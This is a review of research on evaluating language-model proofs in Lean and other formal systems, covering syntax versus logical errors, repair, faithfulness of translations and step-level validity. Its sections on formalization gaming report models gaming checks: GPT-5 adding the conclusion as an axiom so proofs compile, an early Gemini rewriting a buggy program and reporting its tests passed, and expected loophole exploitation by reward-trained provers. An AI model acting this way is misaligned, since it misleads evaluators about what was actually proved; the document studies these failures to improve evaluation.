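Lean experts then examined R1's formal versions of the 71 correct arguments. They found that 70 invented or misused library results, and 70 had errors in Lean's syntax, types or proof structure. None of the formal versions departed from the informal argument. The strict score of zero clearly failed to reflect much of R1's mathematical ability. But an informal proof can satisfy a mathematician while leaving out steps that Lean requires, so R1 would not have scored 71% with its notation repaired.

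Fixing brackets would have made little difference to most Lean proofs. *Towards Advanced Mathematical Reasoning for LLMs via First-Order Logic Theorem Proving* (2025) used another language model to classify errors in proofs by a system based on Claude 3.5. It found 151 type mismatches and 92 unknown names, but only six cases of invalid syntax and three of a faulty strategy. Syntax errors were the least frequent kind in *MA-ProofBench* (2026), which tests theorems in analysis, and *CAM-Bench* (2026) found that failures in applied mathematics were rarely isolated syntax errors.

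Unknown names are much more common. They were the first error in about 49% of Gemini 3 Pro's failed proofs in *VeriSoftBench* (2026), which asks models to prove properties of software. Such an error may be a slip or a gap in the argument, and the compiler's message is the same either way. One proof that Lu and colleagues repaired referred to a lemma called `in_remove_all`, which didn't exist, and PALM found that `in_remove_all_preserve` worked instead. The model had probably got the name wrong. If the library has no suitable lemma, the proof relies on a claim that nobody has proved.

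Some Lean errors are easier to classify. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) has a category for proofs that continue after every goal has been closed. Deleting the extra lines should be enough to fix these, because the argument is already finished. *LeanCat* (2025), a benchmark in category theory, describes a proof that used an empty category when it had to show that something existed. This made the goal impossible to prove, and no correction to the Lean code could have fixed it. Many failed proofs in *MathAdv* (2026) fall between these two cases, since they start from a reasonable idea but lack a necessary step.

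A rejected proof can be very close to a valid one. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) tested whether valid Lean proofs about programs still worked after the programs were reorganised without changing what they did, for example by moving code into a helper function. Many of the proofs stopped working. Changing a single name repaired 51 of 54 eligible proofs that came with the benchmark and 58 of 85 eligible proofs by specialised models. These failures came from changes to the programs, so they don't show how often models make such slips when writing a proof.

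Asking a model to repair a proof is a poor way to find out how close the proof was to being correct. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into correct proofs, for example by swapping one theorem for a similar one. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, fixed only 26.8% of the altered proofs in one attempt, although many needed only a small edit.

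A successful repair by a model is also hard to interpret. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, gave Qwen3.6-27B its own failed proofs of 167 difficult problems. Fifty of the proofs used Lean 3 syntax. On those problems, adding the compiler's error message raised the number solved within four attempts from 8 to 25. On the other 117, the number rose from 10 to 15, which could be chance. The messages were mainly useful for correcting outdated notation, as supporters of repair would expect. But Qwen solved 45 of the 167 problems when it started again, compared with 40 when it saw both the failed proof and the message. The first proof therefore need not have been nearly right for a second attempt to succeed.

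An evaluator can avoid much of the confusion between format errors and logical errors by keeping changes of format separate from changes to the proof. *LLM2Cert* (2026), a system that produces machine-checked mathematical certificates, allows up to three repairs that change only the JSON around a Lean proof and, separately, up to six rounds of repairs to the proof itself. If a benchmark recorded the two kinds of repair separately, readers could see how many proofs passed as written, how many needed only a change of format, and how many passed only after a solver or a model rewrote part of the argument.

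## The case for checking meaning after the checker has accepted

An output can pass the checker without repairs and still be wrong if the model wrote part of what the checker takes for granted: the axioms, the definitions or the target statement. On this view, an accepted output counts as a success only once somebody has confirmed that it means what the task required. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that translates theorems into Lean. According to these instructions, a statement can type-check and have a proof while being wrong, vacuous or trivially true, and this is "the #1 failure mode of autoformalization".

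### Five guards that each let something through

In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) encountered this problem with his program AViD Journal, which reads a mathematics paper, has a language model translate its theorems into Lean, and then searches for earlier versions of the same results. At first, he counted a translation as successful if the Lean file compiled.

In the first run all five files compiled, and all five were empty. A file that contains only this line has no errors in it:

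`import Mathlib`

Porto then required at least one substantive declaration, such as a definition or a theorem. One of the papers concerned congruent numbers, which are whole numbers that equal the area of a right triangle with rational sides. The model wrote:

`def CongruentNumber := True`

This declaration compiles and counts as substantive, but it has nothing to do with triangles. Porto rewrote the prompt to warn more strongly against trivial definitions. With the new prompt, the model defined congruent numbers correctly for the same paper but left out the theorem.

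The fourth failure was a placeholder in the wrong place. Porto's experiments on real papers needed only statements, so his test had to tolerate `sorry` where a proof would go. But a model can also put `sorry` inside a definition, for example:

`def CongruentNumber (n : ℕ) : Prop := sorry`

The line makes CongruentNumber a property of natural numbers, which is enough for later statements about it to type-check, but it does not specify which property.

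Finally, the model translated only half of a theorem. Porto's case was an "if and only if" statement that came out in one direction. A simple equivalent would be to translate "n² is even if and only if n is even" as:

`theorem even_square (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2) → Even n := sorry`

The definitions are right and the statement is true, but the other direction is missing.

Porto read the seven translations that passed in his main study and judged four of them faithful. Of the other three, one had `sorry` in its central definition and one had only half of an equivalence. The third, from percolation theory (the study of how random connections join up), defined an event as the set of all possible outcomes, which makes the event certain. These results can't establish an error rate, because there are only seven cases and Porto chose the translating model for its success on five papers that included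 all four with faithful translations.

He concludes that no syntactic test can determine whether a translation is faithful, and that compile rates put no bound on faithfulness. They do set an upper limit, but no lower one, since every file in his first run compiled and none contained a theorem.

A longer list of checks has the same weakness. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran six systems on 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook and searched the output for eleven suspicious patterns. These included a conclusion that is just `True`, a hypothesis of the form `(h : True)`, and a claim that something exists with no condition on what it is. A statement can avoid all eleven and still name the wrong group. For the 430 exercises they released, a contributor therefore prepared each translation and a second mathematician compared it with the English. The team found this the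 most laborious part of the project, partly because nobody was proving the statements, and trying to prove a statement often exposes mistakes in it.

### Conditions that go missing

Requiring a proof as well as a statement does catch some errors, but not always the worst ones. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A closed interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive, is compact. So is the empty set, which contains no point at which a function could attain anything, so the Lean version needs a hypothesis that the set K is not empty. Without it, the statement is:

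`theorem evt_B {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) : ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

It type-checks, but it is false. Now restore the hypothesis and swap "there is" and "for all" in the conclusion:

`∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

This means that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. An evaluator who requires a proof will reject the version that lacks one technical condition and accept the version that no longer states the theorem. The English sentence doesn't mention emptiness either, so a model that leaves out the condition has arguably translated it word for word.

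In a premise, by contrast, a missing condition gives the model more to work with. Take the premise "if someone is blue then they are nice", which should become:

`axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Blue x → Nice x`

If the model drops "Blue x →", everyone is nice, and it can prove that the cat is nice without knowing the cat's colour.

A formal statement can also become too easy if it omits a condition on something that has to exist. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of an exercise to prove that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. Sylow p-subgroups are certain subgroups tied to the number p, and "normal" is a symmetry condition that most subgroups don't satisfy. The Lean version omits the requirement that p be prime. With p = 1, the subgroup contains only the identity element, which makes it normal in any group. Ammanamanchi and colleagues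 also compared the ProofNet benchmark with a version in which people had repaired weakened statements. The provers they tested did worse on the repaired version, which suggests that some of the original successes had depended on statements that were too easy.

### Premises that prove anything

The shortest way to prove a statement is to assume it:

`axiom h : P`

`theorem goal : P := h`

When the evaluator writes the target and forbids new axioms, a list of the axioms used exposes this. The faults that Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified by machine include 199 unsound axioms, all in one benchmark, ProverBench. But when the model translates an argument from English, the premises are also axioms, so `h` appears in the list with the legitimate ones.

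Contradictory premises are harder to spot because each one can look reasonable by itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give this minimal case:

`theorem broken (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : P x`

No whole number is both negative and positive. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the theorem has a valid proof whatever P is.

In an early version of the benchmark CombiBench, the contradiction was less obvious. One problem concerned an infinite sequence of letters that repeats every N places, where N is the smallest number for which this is true and is greater than 2. The Lean version expressed "smallest" as follows:

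`(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')`

The hypothesis in the formal statement rules out every natural number below N as a period, including 0. But moving a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so by Lean's definition every sequence has period 0. A model could derive this contradiction in a few lines and use it to prove the required result without doing any of the combinatorics. The benchmark's creators later corrected the problem, which needed only the extra condition that N' is greater than 0. The error was in the evaluator's own statement, so a rule against changing the target would have preserved it.

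Contradictions can also enter from published mathematics. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes the formalization of a new result in geometry that relied on earlier papers. An AI agent found wrong claims in two of these sources, although deriving a formal contradiction from them in Lean would not have been easy. The team then replaced the sources one at a time with formal proofs. It also considered whether its definitions might be impossible to satisfy, in which case the main theorems would apply to no geometric object. The team argues that any remaining error would have to have supported "a massive body of normal-looking mathematical deduction" without the language model noticing. That argument is fair for a project whose members read the statements and checked some of the sources by hand, but it offers no reassurance about a benchmark that only counts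 accepted files.

### Do models exploit the gap?

These examples show what a checker will accept, but not whether models take advantage of it. Kim and colleagues tested this with two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 303 logic problems written in English, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion. The model had to answer that the conclusion was true, false or uncertain, and to support "true" or "false" with a Lean proof.

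Kim and colleagues define *formalization gaming* as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof to compile when a faithful translation would not have. The definition refers only to the result, so it doesn't require an intention to cheat.

In the one-pass version, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together, with up to three attempts to get them to compile. Kim and colleagues ran it under three conditions:

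- *Baseline*: the model was free to give any of the three answers.
- *Directed*: each problem ran twice, once with instructions to prove the conclusion true and once with instructions to prove it false. The model could report failure.
- *Nudged*: the same, with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and without the worked example of a model reporting failure.

A simple test for unfaithful translation is to ask the model to prove each conclusion and, separately, to refute it. Consistent premises cannot entail both a conclusion and its negation, so a model that succeeds at both tasks has probably changed the translation to suit the instruction.

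Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. In the baseline, the models answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and their "true" and "false" answers were correct 94% to 98% of the time. When told to prove a particular answer, either "true" or "false", they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. That was often the right response, since at most one of those two instructions can be carried out honestly.

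Kim and colleagues then had an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, examine 124 wrong answers that came with compiled proofs. It classified 95 of the translations as faithful. Of the 29 unfaithful ones, 11 added common-sense knowledge that was not in the premises, and only two assumed the conclusion. The hint may have had some effect, because 17 of 49 wrong answers in the nudged condition used unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two. These numbers are small, though, and most of the difference came from problems whose correct answer was "uncertain".

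### Added axioms and altered premises

The two-stage version separated translation from proof. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. It then received this file back with the original English and had to supply the proof without changing anything else. Fixing the axioms first might keep the model from choosing ones that make the proof easier.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of its 909 runs. Kim and colleagues set aside two that involved faulty problems and classified the other 105:

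| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common-sense knowledge not in the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that made the premises contradictory | 12 |
| Another unfaithful axiom | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a fallback. It added them on 88 problems, and on 73 of those it did so in some runs but not in others. On those 73 problems, the runs with an added axiom took an average of 2.06 proof attempts, against 1.31 for the runs without one.

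The experiment may have encouraged this behaviour. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model that noticed a bad translation in the second stage could not go back and correct it. The only worked example it saw was a successful proof, and although it could still answer "uncertain", the instructions for that stage didn't show how to leave a proof unfinished. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* instructs an agent in the same situation to keep the faithful statement, leave its proof unfinished and flag the difficulty, rather than prove an unfaithful one.

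DeepSeek-R1 altered the axioms in only two runs. When it went wrong, the mistake was usually already in its translation. One problem shows the difference between the two models. A premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place and the conclusion as a statement about an event:

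`axiom P3 : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo`

`theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics`

To connect them, it needed a rule that whoever wins the most medals in the place where an event is held wins the most medals at that event. It didn't supply the rule and instead added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 gave the premise and the conclusion the same translation:

`axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic`

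`theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic`

The proof was then trivial, and the judge missed the substitution. DeepSeek-R1 gave the expected answer, "true". GPT-5 answered "uncertain" even though its file compiled, apparently because it treated the added axiom as illegitimate. GPT-5 therefore got the problem wrong despite having the more faithful premise, and counting compiled proofs would have credited it with a result that differed from its answer.

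Comparing the files from the two stages easily reveals GPT-5's additions. It doesn't reveal DeepSeek-R1's error, which is already in the file that the evaluator would treat as the reference. Locking the translation also did not improve accuracy. On FOLIO, wrong "true" and "false" answers with compiled proofs rose from 21 in the baseline to 111 for GPT-5, and from 20 to 72 for DeepSeek-R1.

### Errors without a strategy

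The translation in the medals example is unfaithful because it hides a step that the task was meant to test, whether or not the model was exploiting the checker. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace includes the remark that its interpretation "would make the theorem trivial", which could suggest cheating. But most people would also take "won the most medals in Tokyo" to refer to the Tokyo Olympics, so the model may have been reading the sentence in the ordinary way.

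Other work also points to causes that don't involve a plan to deceive a checker. *Know Your Limits*, a study of contracts, reports that language models often rely on assumptions that the text doesn't contain.

A lawyer might fill in the same assumptions without noticing, but in a formal proof each of them is an extra premise.

A model can also go wrong by improving what it was given. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which an early version of Gemini received a sorting program with a deliberate bug and had to write tests for it. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, ran its tests on the new version and reported that they passed. A model that translates a flawed proof can make the same mistake by filling a gap that the translation should have preserved. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*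 (2026) has a model reword proofs, and guards against this mistake by telling the model that "your job is translation, not editing" and that it should keep even wrong passages as they are.

An evaluator can therefore reject an output without knowing why the model produced it. The cause matters more for preventing errors. Forbidding new axioms would stop a model from assuming the conclusion, but not from misreading a premise.

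### Faulty questions and undetected errors

Defenders of the models can reply that many of the apparent errors came from the datasets. Kim and colleagues found eight faulty problems in FOLIO, seven with contradictory premises and one with a wrong label. In one story, James works in the lab according to one premise and does not work there according to another. Any conclusion and its negation can both be proved from a faithful translation of those premises. Before they removed the faulty problems, each model had proved both the conclusion and its negation in 7 to 11 FOLIO problems, depending on the condition. Afterwards the range was 0 to 4.

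The reply is less convincing for Multi-LogiEval, because some of its questions are ambiguous. For example, "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" could mean that sunburn implies sunny weather, or that Alex was sunburnt and the weather was sunny. The premises support different answers to the two readings. Among the proofs that contradicted the expected answer, Kim and colleagues traced 33 errors to ambiguity or a reversed negation in the question, but 27 to unfaithful translation.

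A valid proof from a faithful translation cannot establish something that the premises don't support. For each of the 95 wrong answers that the judge classed as faithful, either the problem was faulty or ambiguous, the model's answer didn't match what it had proved, or the judge missed an error in the translation. The total doesn't separate these cases, so it would be wrong to count all 95 as evidence of good translation.

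The judge missed some errors. In one FOLIO problem, the conclusion concerned "a design by Max", and DeepSeek-R1 translated this as a design that Max adores. The change was explicit in its reasoning trace, but the judge didn't flag it. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six missed errors, as well as some cases where the judge had rejected a formula logically equivalent to the right one.

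The study also provides little evidence about models under stronger pressure to get proofs accepted. Its only nudge was a mild hint, and neither model was being trained on the task. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect that provers trained by reinforcement learning to produce accepted proofs will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

The largest gap is in checking correct answers. Kim and colleagues looked for unfaithfulness mainly where a wrong answer, proofs in both directions, or a change between stages signaled a problem. They checked only a sample of the correct answers. In a one-pass test, a model that mistranslates a premise and still reaches the expected answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the Olympic medals, shows none of those signs of a problem.

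## How often well-formed proofs contain invalid steps

If the evaluator supplies the premises in a formal language, the model can't mistranslate them, and a program can check each step of its proof. The evaluator can then count how many well-formed proofs are valid. In a study by Yang and colleagues of proofs about ontologies, the share of well-formed proofs that failed ranged from about 2% to more than 90%, depending on the model and the problems.

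### Proofs about ontologies

An ontology is a collection of statements, called axioms, about how categories relate to each other. One axiom might be that every graduate is a student, and another that every student is enrolled in some course. OWL is a widely used language for writing ontologies. Snomed CT, a medical ontology, has more than 350,000 axioms.

A *justification* for a conclusion is a set of axioms that entails it and contains nothing superfluous, so that leaving out any one axiom would break the argument. Yang and colleagues put a worked example in the prompt. It uses letters and logical symbols, but these everyday axioms have the same structure:

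1. A pet owner is anyone who owns a pet.
2. Every dog is a pet and a mammal.
3. A dog owner is an adult who owns a dog.
4. A registered owner is a pet owner with a licence.
5. Every dog owner has a licence and pays a yearly fee.
6. Every dog owner lives in the city.

Axioms 1 to 5 are a justification for "every dog owner is a registered owner". Axiom 6 is irrelevant.

In the standard test, the model receives a justification mixed with an equal number of irrelevant axioms and must answer in three parts. It first lists the axioms it needs, here 1 to 5. It then reduces each axiom to what the argument requires, so axiom 2 becomes "every dog is a pet". Finally, it derives the conclusion in steps. Axioms 1, 2 and 3 imply that every dog owner is a pet owner, and adding axioms 4 and 5 implies that every dog owner is a registered owner.

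A program called ELK, which works out what follows from a set of ontology axioms, checks whether each step follows from the premises it cites. A step also fails if it relies on the conclusion of an earlier step that failed. A derivation is fully correct if all its steps pass and it reaches the target.

Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 350 conclusions from Snomed CT. The table gives the results for six of the models when the prompt included a list of inference rules. The last three columns cover only the well-formed outputs.

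| Model | Well formed | Steps that pass | Average number of steps | Fully correct derivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83% | 97% | 7.9 | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 94% | 7.3 | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 89% | 9.8 | 52% |
| Magistral Small | 34% | 79% | 6.2 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 97% | 53% | 4.9 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.7% | 61% | 7.1 | 6.6% |

Qwen2.5-32B followed the format in all but one case, yet only about 23 of its derivations were fully correct. Many of the others probably went wrong when the model selected axioms, before the first inference. Its selected axioms overlapped with the justification by only 40% on average, compared with 99% for o4-mini, and a derivation that lacks a necessary axiom cannot reach the target by valid steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that models with results like these have mostly learned the structure of the answer without understanding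 the reasoning.

Even on simpler problems, some models write well-formed derivations that are incorrect. In GO-Plus, an ontology about genes, most axioms place one category inside another. All of o4-mini's outputs on these problems were well formed, and 98% of its derivations were correct. For Qwen2.5-32B, 96% of outputs were well formed, but only 12% of derivations were correct.

### Why a few bad steps spoil many proofs

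Qwen3-32B got 94% of its steps right but only 72% of its derivations. Its derivations averaged about seven steps. If each step had an independent 94% chance of being valid, the chance that all seven were valid would be

0.94⁷ ≈ 0.65.

About a third of the derivations would then contain a bad step, even though only 6% of steps were bad. For Qwen2.5-32B, whose steps passed 61% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.61⁷, so about 3% of derivations would have no bad steps.

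The true figures, 72% and 6.6%, are somewhat higher than calculated because invalid steps tend to occur together. An early mistake can make several later steps invalid in the same derivation without affecting other derivations. Step-wise accuracy can still mislead. If each step has a 94% chance of being valid, the same calculation gives a 20-step proof only a 29% chance of being entirely valid.

### When hard logic breaks the format

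o4-mini's format rate depended heavily on the difficulty of the logic, even though the three headings are the same in every problem.

Many conclusions in Snomed CT follow from a simple chain, in which one category lies inside a second, the second inside a third, and so on. Such a chain needs one axiom per link. Other conclusions require the model to combine several axioms to get a single link, as the first three axioms about dog owners do. Yang and colleagues collected 261 hard cases in which the justification had at least three more axioms than the chain had links. They ran o4-mini on these without inference rules or a worked example:

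| | Ordinary cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | 92% | 52% |
| Steps that pass | 92% | 80% |
| Fully correct derivations | 80% | 32% |

The format rate may have dropped because of the length limit rather than because models failed to follow the format. Each model had a limit of 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments), and a model that uses most of them to work out a difficult answer may run out before it has written all three parts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a high format rate may only mean that a model's reasoning is brief.

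Doubling the limit to 10,000 tokens on ordinary problems written in English raised o4-mini's format rate only from 84% to 85%. Hard problems may need far more tokens, so this doesn't rule out truncation. Adding irrelevant axioms had a similar effect to making the logic harder. As the number of irrelevant axioms per needed axiom rose from one to twenty, the format rate fell from 92% to 62%, and the share of well-formed derivations that were fully correct fell from 80% to 56%.

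A change to the prompt can also improve the format and damage the logic. When Yang and colleagues removed the worked example from Qwen3-32B's prompt, many more of its outputs had the right format, but most were correct only in form. On Snomed CT, they report that 62% of derivations were fully correct with the example and 3.8% without it. They describe these as shares of all outputs, but the 62% matches their main result for well-formed outputs only, which made up 30% of the total. As a share of all outputs, it would be about 18%, still nearly five times the result without the example. An evaluator who chose the prompt by its format rate would therefore have removed the example, the part of the prompt that most improved correctness.

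The list of inference rules raised Qwen3-32B's format rate from 30% to 74% and the share of its well-formed derivations that were correct from 62% to 72%. For o4-mini, the same list lowered the format rate from 92% to 83% but raised the share of well-formed derivations that were correct from 86% to 93%. The format rate therefore can't substitute for validity, even when the model and the problems stay the same.

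### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Most tests of logic let the model explain its answer in ordinary prose, which a program like ELK cannot check directly. In *Beyond Correctness* (not Porto's paper with the same main title), Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a system called MATP to translate such explanations into first-order logic. They applied it to 10,830 answers that ten models gave to 1,083 problems.

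GPT-4o translates the premises, the conclusion and each sentence of the explanation. Vampire, an automated theorem prover, then tests whether each sentence follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither. MATP then tests whether the sentences that follow from the premises are enough by themselves to establish the correct answer. It can therefore distinguish a right answer with a sound proof from one with harmless extra errors, an incomplete argument, or no real argument. For wrong answers, it records whether the explanation also contained an unsupported step.

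In one problem, GPT-3.5 was asked whether Fiona was not big. It proved that Anne was big and still gave the right answer about Fiona. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stated that "Sally is a gorpus", which the premises did not support, and built an orderly chain of reasoning on it. In another problem, every step in GPT-4o's reasoning was correct but its final answer was wrong.

On ProntoQA-OOD, a dataset that uses invented words so that models can't rely on what they know, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how often they gave valid proofs. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's explanations had no faulty steps and contained a complete proof. Llama 3.1 8B often got the answer right without giving a valid proof.

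MATP can miss invalid inferences because it checks each sentence against the premises as a whole, not against the sentences before it. For example, if a model writes "Anne is big, so Fiona is green" and the premises entail that Fiona is green for some other reason, the sentence passes even though the inference is invalid.

Translation errors can also make a correct explanation appear flawed. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet, which is true by definition. GPT-4o translated this as "every dog is a pet", and MATP marked it as unsupported. Such errors are rare in datasets with simple sentences, where MATP failed to analyse only about 1% of the answers. It failed to analyse 32% of the answers to FOLIO, whose sentences are closer to everyday English, so its FOLIO results are much weaker evidence about the models.

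Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, address MATP's first weakness by requiring the model to list the premises and earlier conclusions that each step uses. A solver then tests the new conclusion against only those statements, and later steps can't rely on a conclusion that failed. Separate tests cover the step's form, whether its conclusion follows, and whether the model applied the rule it named. One of their examples is an argument that Alex lacks access because he isn't a manager. Managers have access, but that doesn't mean nobody else does, and the premises show that Alex has access as an engineer.

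A proof can also be faulty without containing an invalid inference. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, asked ten reasoning models for prose proofs of 200 mathematical statements, from middle-school to undergraduate level. To prove that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. The conclusion follows, but the claim about straight lines is usually derived from the inequality Gemini had to prove. A solver given this claim as a premise would accept the argument, so someone has to decide what a proof may assume.

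The best model in that study got no more than 60% of the proofs right, and some models got fewer than 20%. These figures are less certain than ELK's because the grader was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also graded its own proofs. Some of the error types Guo and colleagues describe are basic mistakes in logic or algebra. For example, a model might conclude from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d. This fails when a = 1, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 5, because 0 is not less than −3.

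### Steps that models reject when they see them alone

A model might write an invalid step because it doesn't know what follows from what. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that this is often not the reason. They gave models 300 problems that were harder than the ones they used to study the repair of notation. Many were familiar puzzles in disguise, such as showing that a certain network can't be coloured with three colours. For these problems, they replaced all of NDL's inference rules with one kind of step:

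`p from p1, ..., pn`

A step can cite up to five formulas, all of which must be in the assumption base. A SAT solver accepts the step if its conclusion follows from those formulas. Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduced the five-formula limit after OpenAI's models tried to derive the target from all the premises in one line.

Notation mattered much less when models had no rules to confuse. Repairing the syntax raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, from 67% to 72%, and that of GPT-5.2 from 49% to 53%. In most of the strongest models' failed proofs, the first error was logical. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also read 30 of GPT-5's proofs that had failed to parse and found that most contained a logical error later on.

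Many of the invalid steps were very simple. In one proof, GPT-5.2 wrote:

`A15 from a16-or-a15;`

The name on the right stands for "A16 or A15", which doesn't entail A15. GPT-5.2 rejected this inference when Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked about it separately, and gave the counterexample in which A16 is true and A15 is false. Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from "A4 implies A10" and A10, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It also rejected the step when it was given the step alone.

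Arkoudas and Batzoglou repeated this test with nine leading models, using one invalid step from each proof that had at least one. The models rejected every step and rated the questions as very easy. Since none of the steps was valid, a model that always answered "no" would also have scored perfectly. But the models also gave suitable counterexamples, which shows that they could identify why the steps were wrong.

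To measure this kind of inconsistency, Arkoudas and Batzoglou propose an *Epistemic Stability Index*. Let f be the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model itself rejects. The index is

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5f) / log 6.

The index equals 1 if no proof contains such a step and 0 if every proof does. The logarithm makes the index fall quickly when f is small, so even occasional contradictions lower it substantially.

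The table compares the index with the raw share of proofs and with an estimate of how many proof lines contained a logical error.

| Model | Lines with a logical error | Proofs with a step the model rejects | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 19% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 20% | 0.61 |
| o3 | 3.1% | 26% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.2% | 30% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.0% | 41% | 0.38 |
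| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 53% | 0.27 |

As with the ontology proofs, a low rate of invalid lines can leave many proofs flawed, but how many depends on how the errors are distributed. Claude Opus 4.5 made more errors per line than GPT-5.1 but had fewer flawed proofs, so the models' ranking depends on which measure is used. Claude made about 1,660 logical errors, or roughly 18 per flawed proof, while GPT-5.1 made about 340, or roughly three per flawed proof.

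Because the index uses a logarithm, subtracting it from 1 does not give the share of proofs with contradictions. Arkoudas and Batzoglou interpret GPT-5.2's index of 0.62 as a nearly 40% chance that one of its proofs conflicts with its own judgments, but only 58 of its 300 proofs (19%) did. Five of the nine models had an index below 0.5, but only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had contradictions in more than half of their proofs. The paper also wrongly states that any model below 0.5 contradicts itself in most of its proofs.

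A model can also raise its index by declining to write a proof, because an empty proof contains no step that the model could later reject. On some problems, o3 did this. Its index is slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5's, although it solved only 22% of the problems and Claude solved 44%. The index is therefore more useful as a measure of reasoning when it is reported alongside accuracy.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou favour the explanation that models know these simple facts about logic but don't apply them reliably while writing a long proof. If so, the same models should find many of their errors afterwards if they check one step at a time. Finding errors while reading a whole proof is harder. In a related task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou corrupted 53 proofs and asked models to find the first error in each. Gemini 3 Pro located it in 91% of the proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 75% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

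Checking one step at a time may also help with much more advanced mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares whole-proof and step-by-step checking on 21 research-level proofs, ten of which experts had judged invalid. A model that examined each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten, and a step-by-step procedure caught all of them. With so few invalid proofs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

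### Results from late 2026

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do much better on the same problems. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five later models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus-5.5, on a different task: proving that two programs, such as an original and an optimised version, always behave the same way. The 200 pairs of programs were written in two small languages with unfamiliar symbols. In one language, the conditions for loops and "if" statements also had the reverse of their usual effect.

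A proof divides the two programs into matching fragments. For each pair, the model states how the programs' variables are related before and after the fragments run. A checker tests these claims and whether they fit together. The model can also explicitly assume a claim, which then needs separate confirmation.

When the models could argue in ordinary prose, each gave the right verdict on at least 66% of the pairs. The checker accepted between 36% and 94% of their formal proofs on the first attempt. The verdicts are weak evidence of good reasoning because every pair was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have been right every time.

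One of the pairs was a program for drawing the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, and a faster version of it. Opus-5.5 correctly concluded that they were equivalent. In its prose argument, it claimed that x and y had the same values in both programs at the start of each pass through the main loop. But Wang and colleagues constructed a run in which the second pass began with x = 0 in one program and x = 5 in the other. The original program reset the variables at the end of a pass, while the faster one reset them after the next pass had begun. In its formal proof, Opus-5.5 eventually gave a correct relation that covered the time between the two resets.

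Malformed proofs are rejected along with invalid ones, so the acceptance rate doesn't directly measure invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues looked more narrowly at GPT-6-Luna's first attempts that contained assumptions, all of which a solver had confirmed. In 14.3% of these attempts, the solver still refuted one of the inferences connecting the claims. GPT-6-Luna had made true claims about parts of the programs but joined them with a step that didn't follow.

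The newer models also made mistakes when judging their own claims, accepting 27 of the 411 (6.6%) that the solver refuted. These claims are more complicated than "A15 follows from A16 or A15", so the result doesn't conflict with the perfect scores that Arkoudas and Batzoglou found. It suggests that asking a model to review its own steps will miss some of the harder errors.

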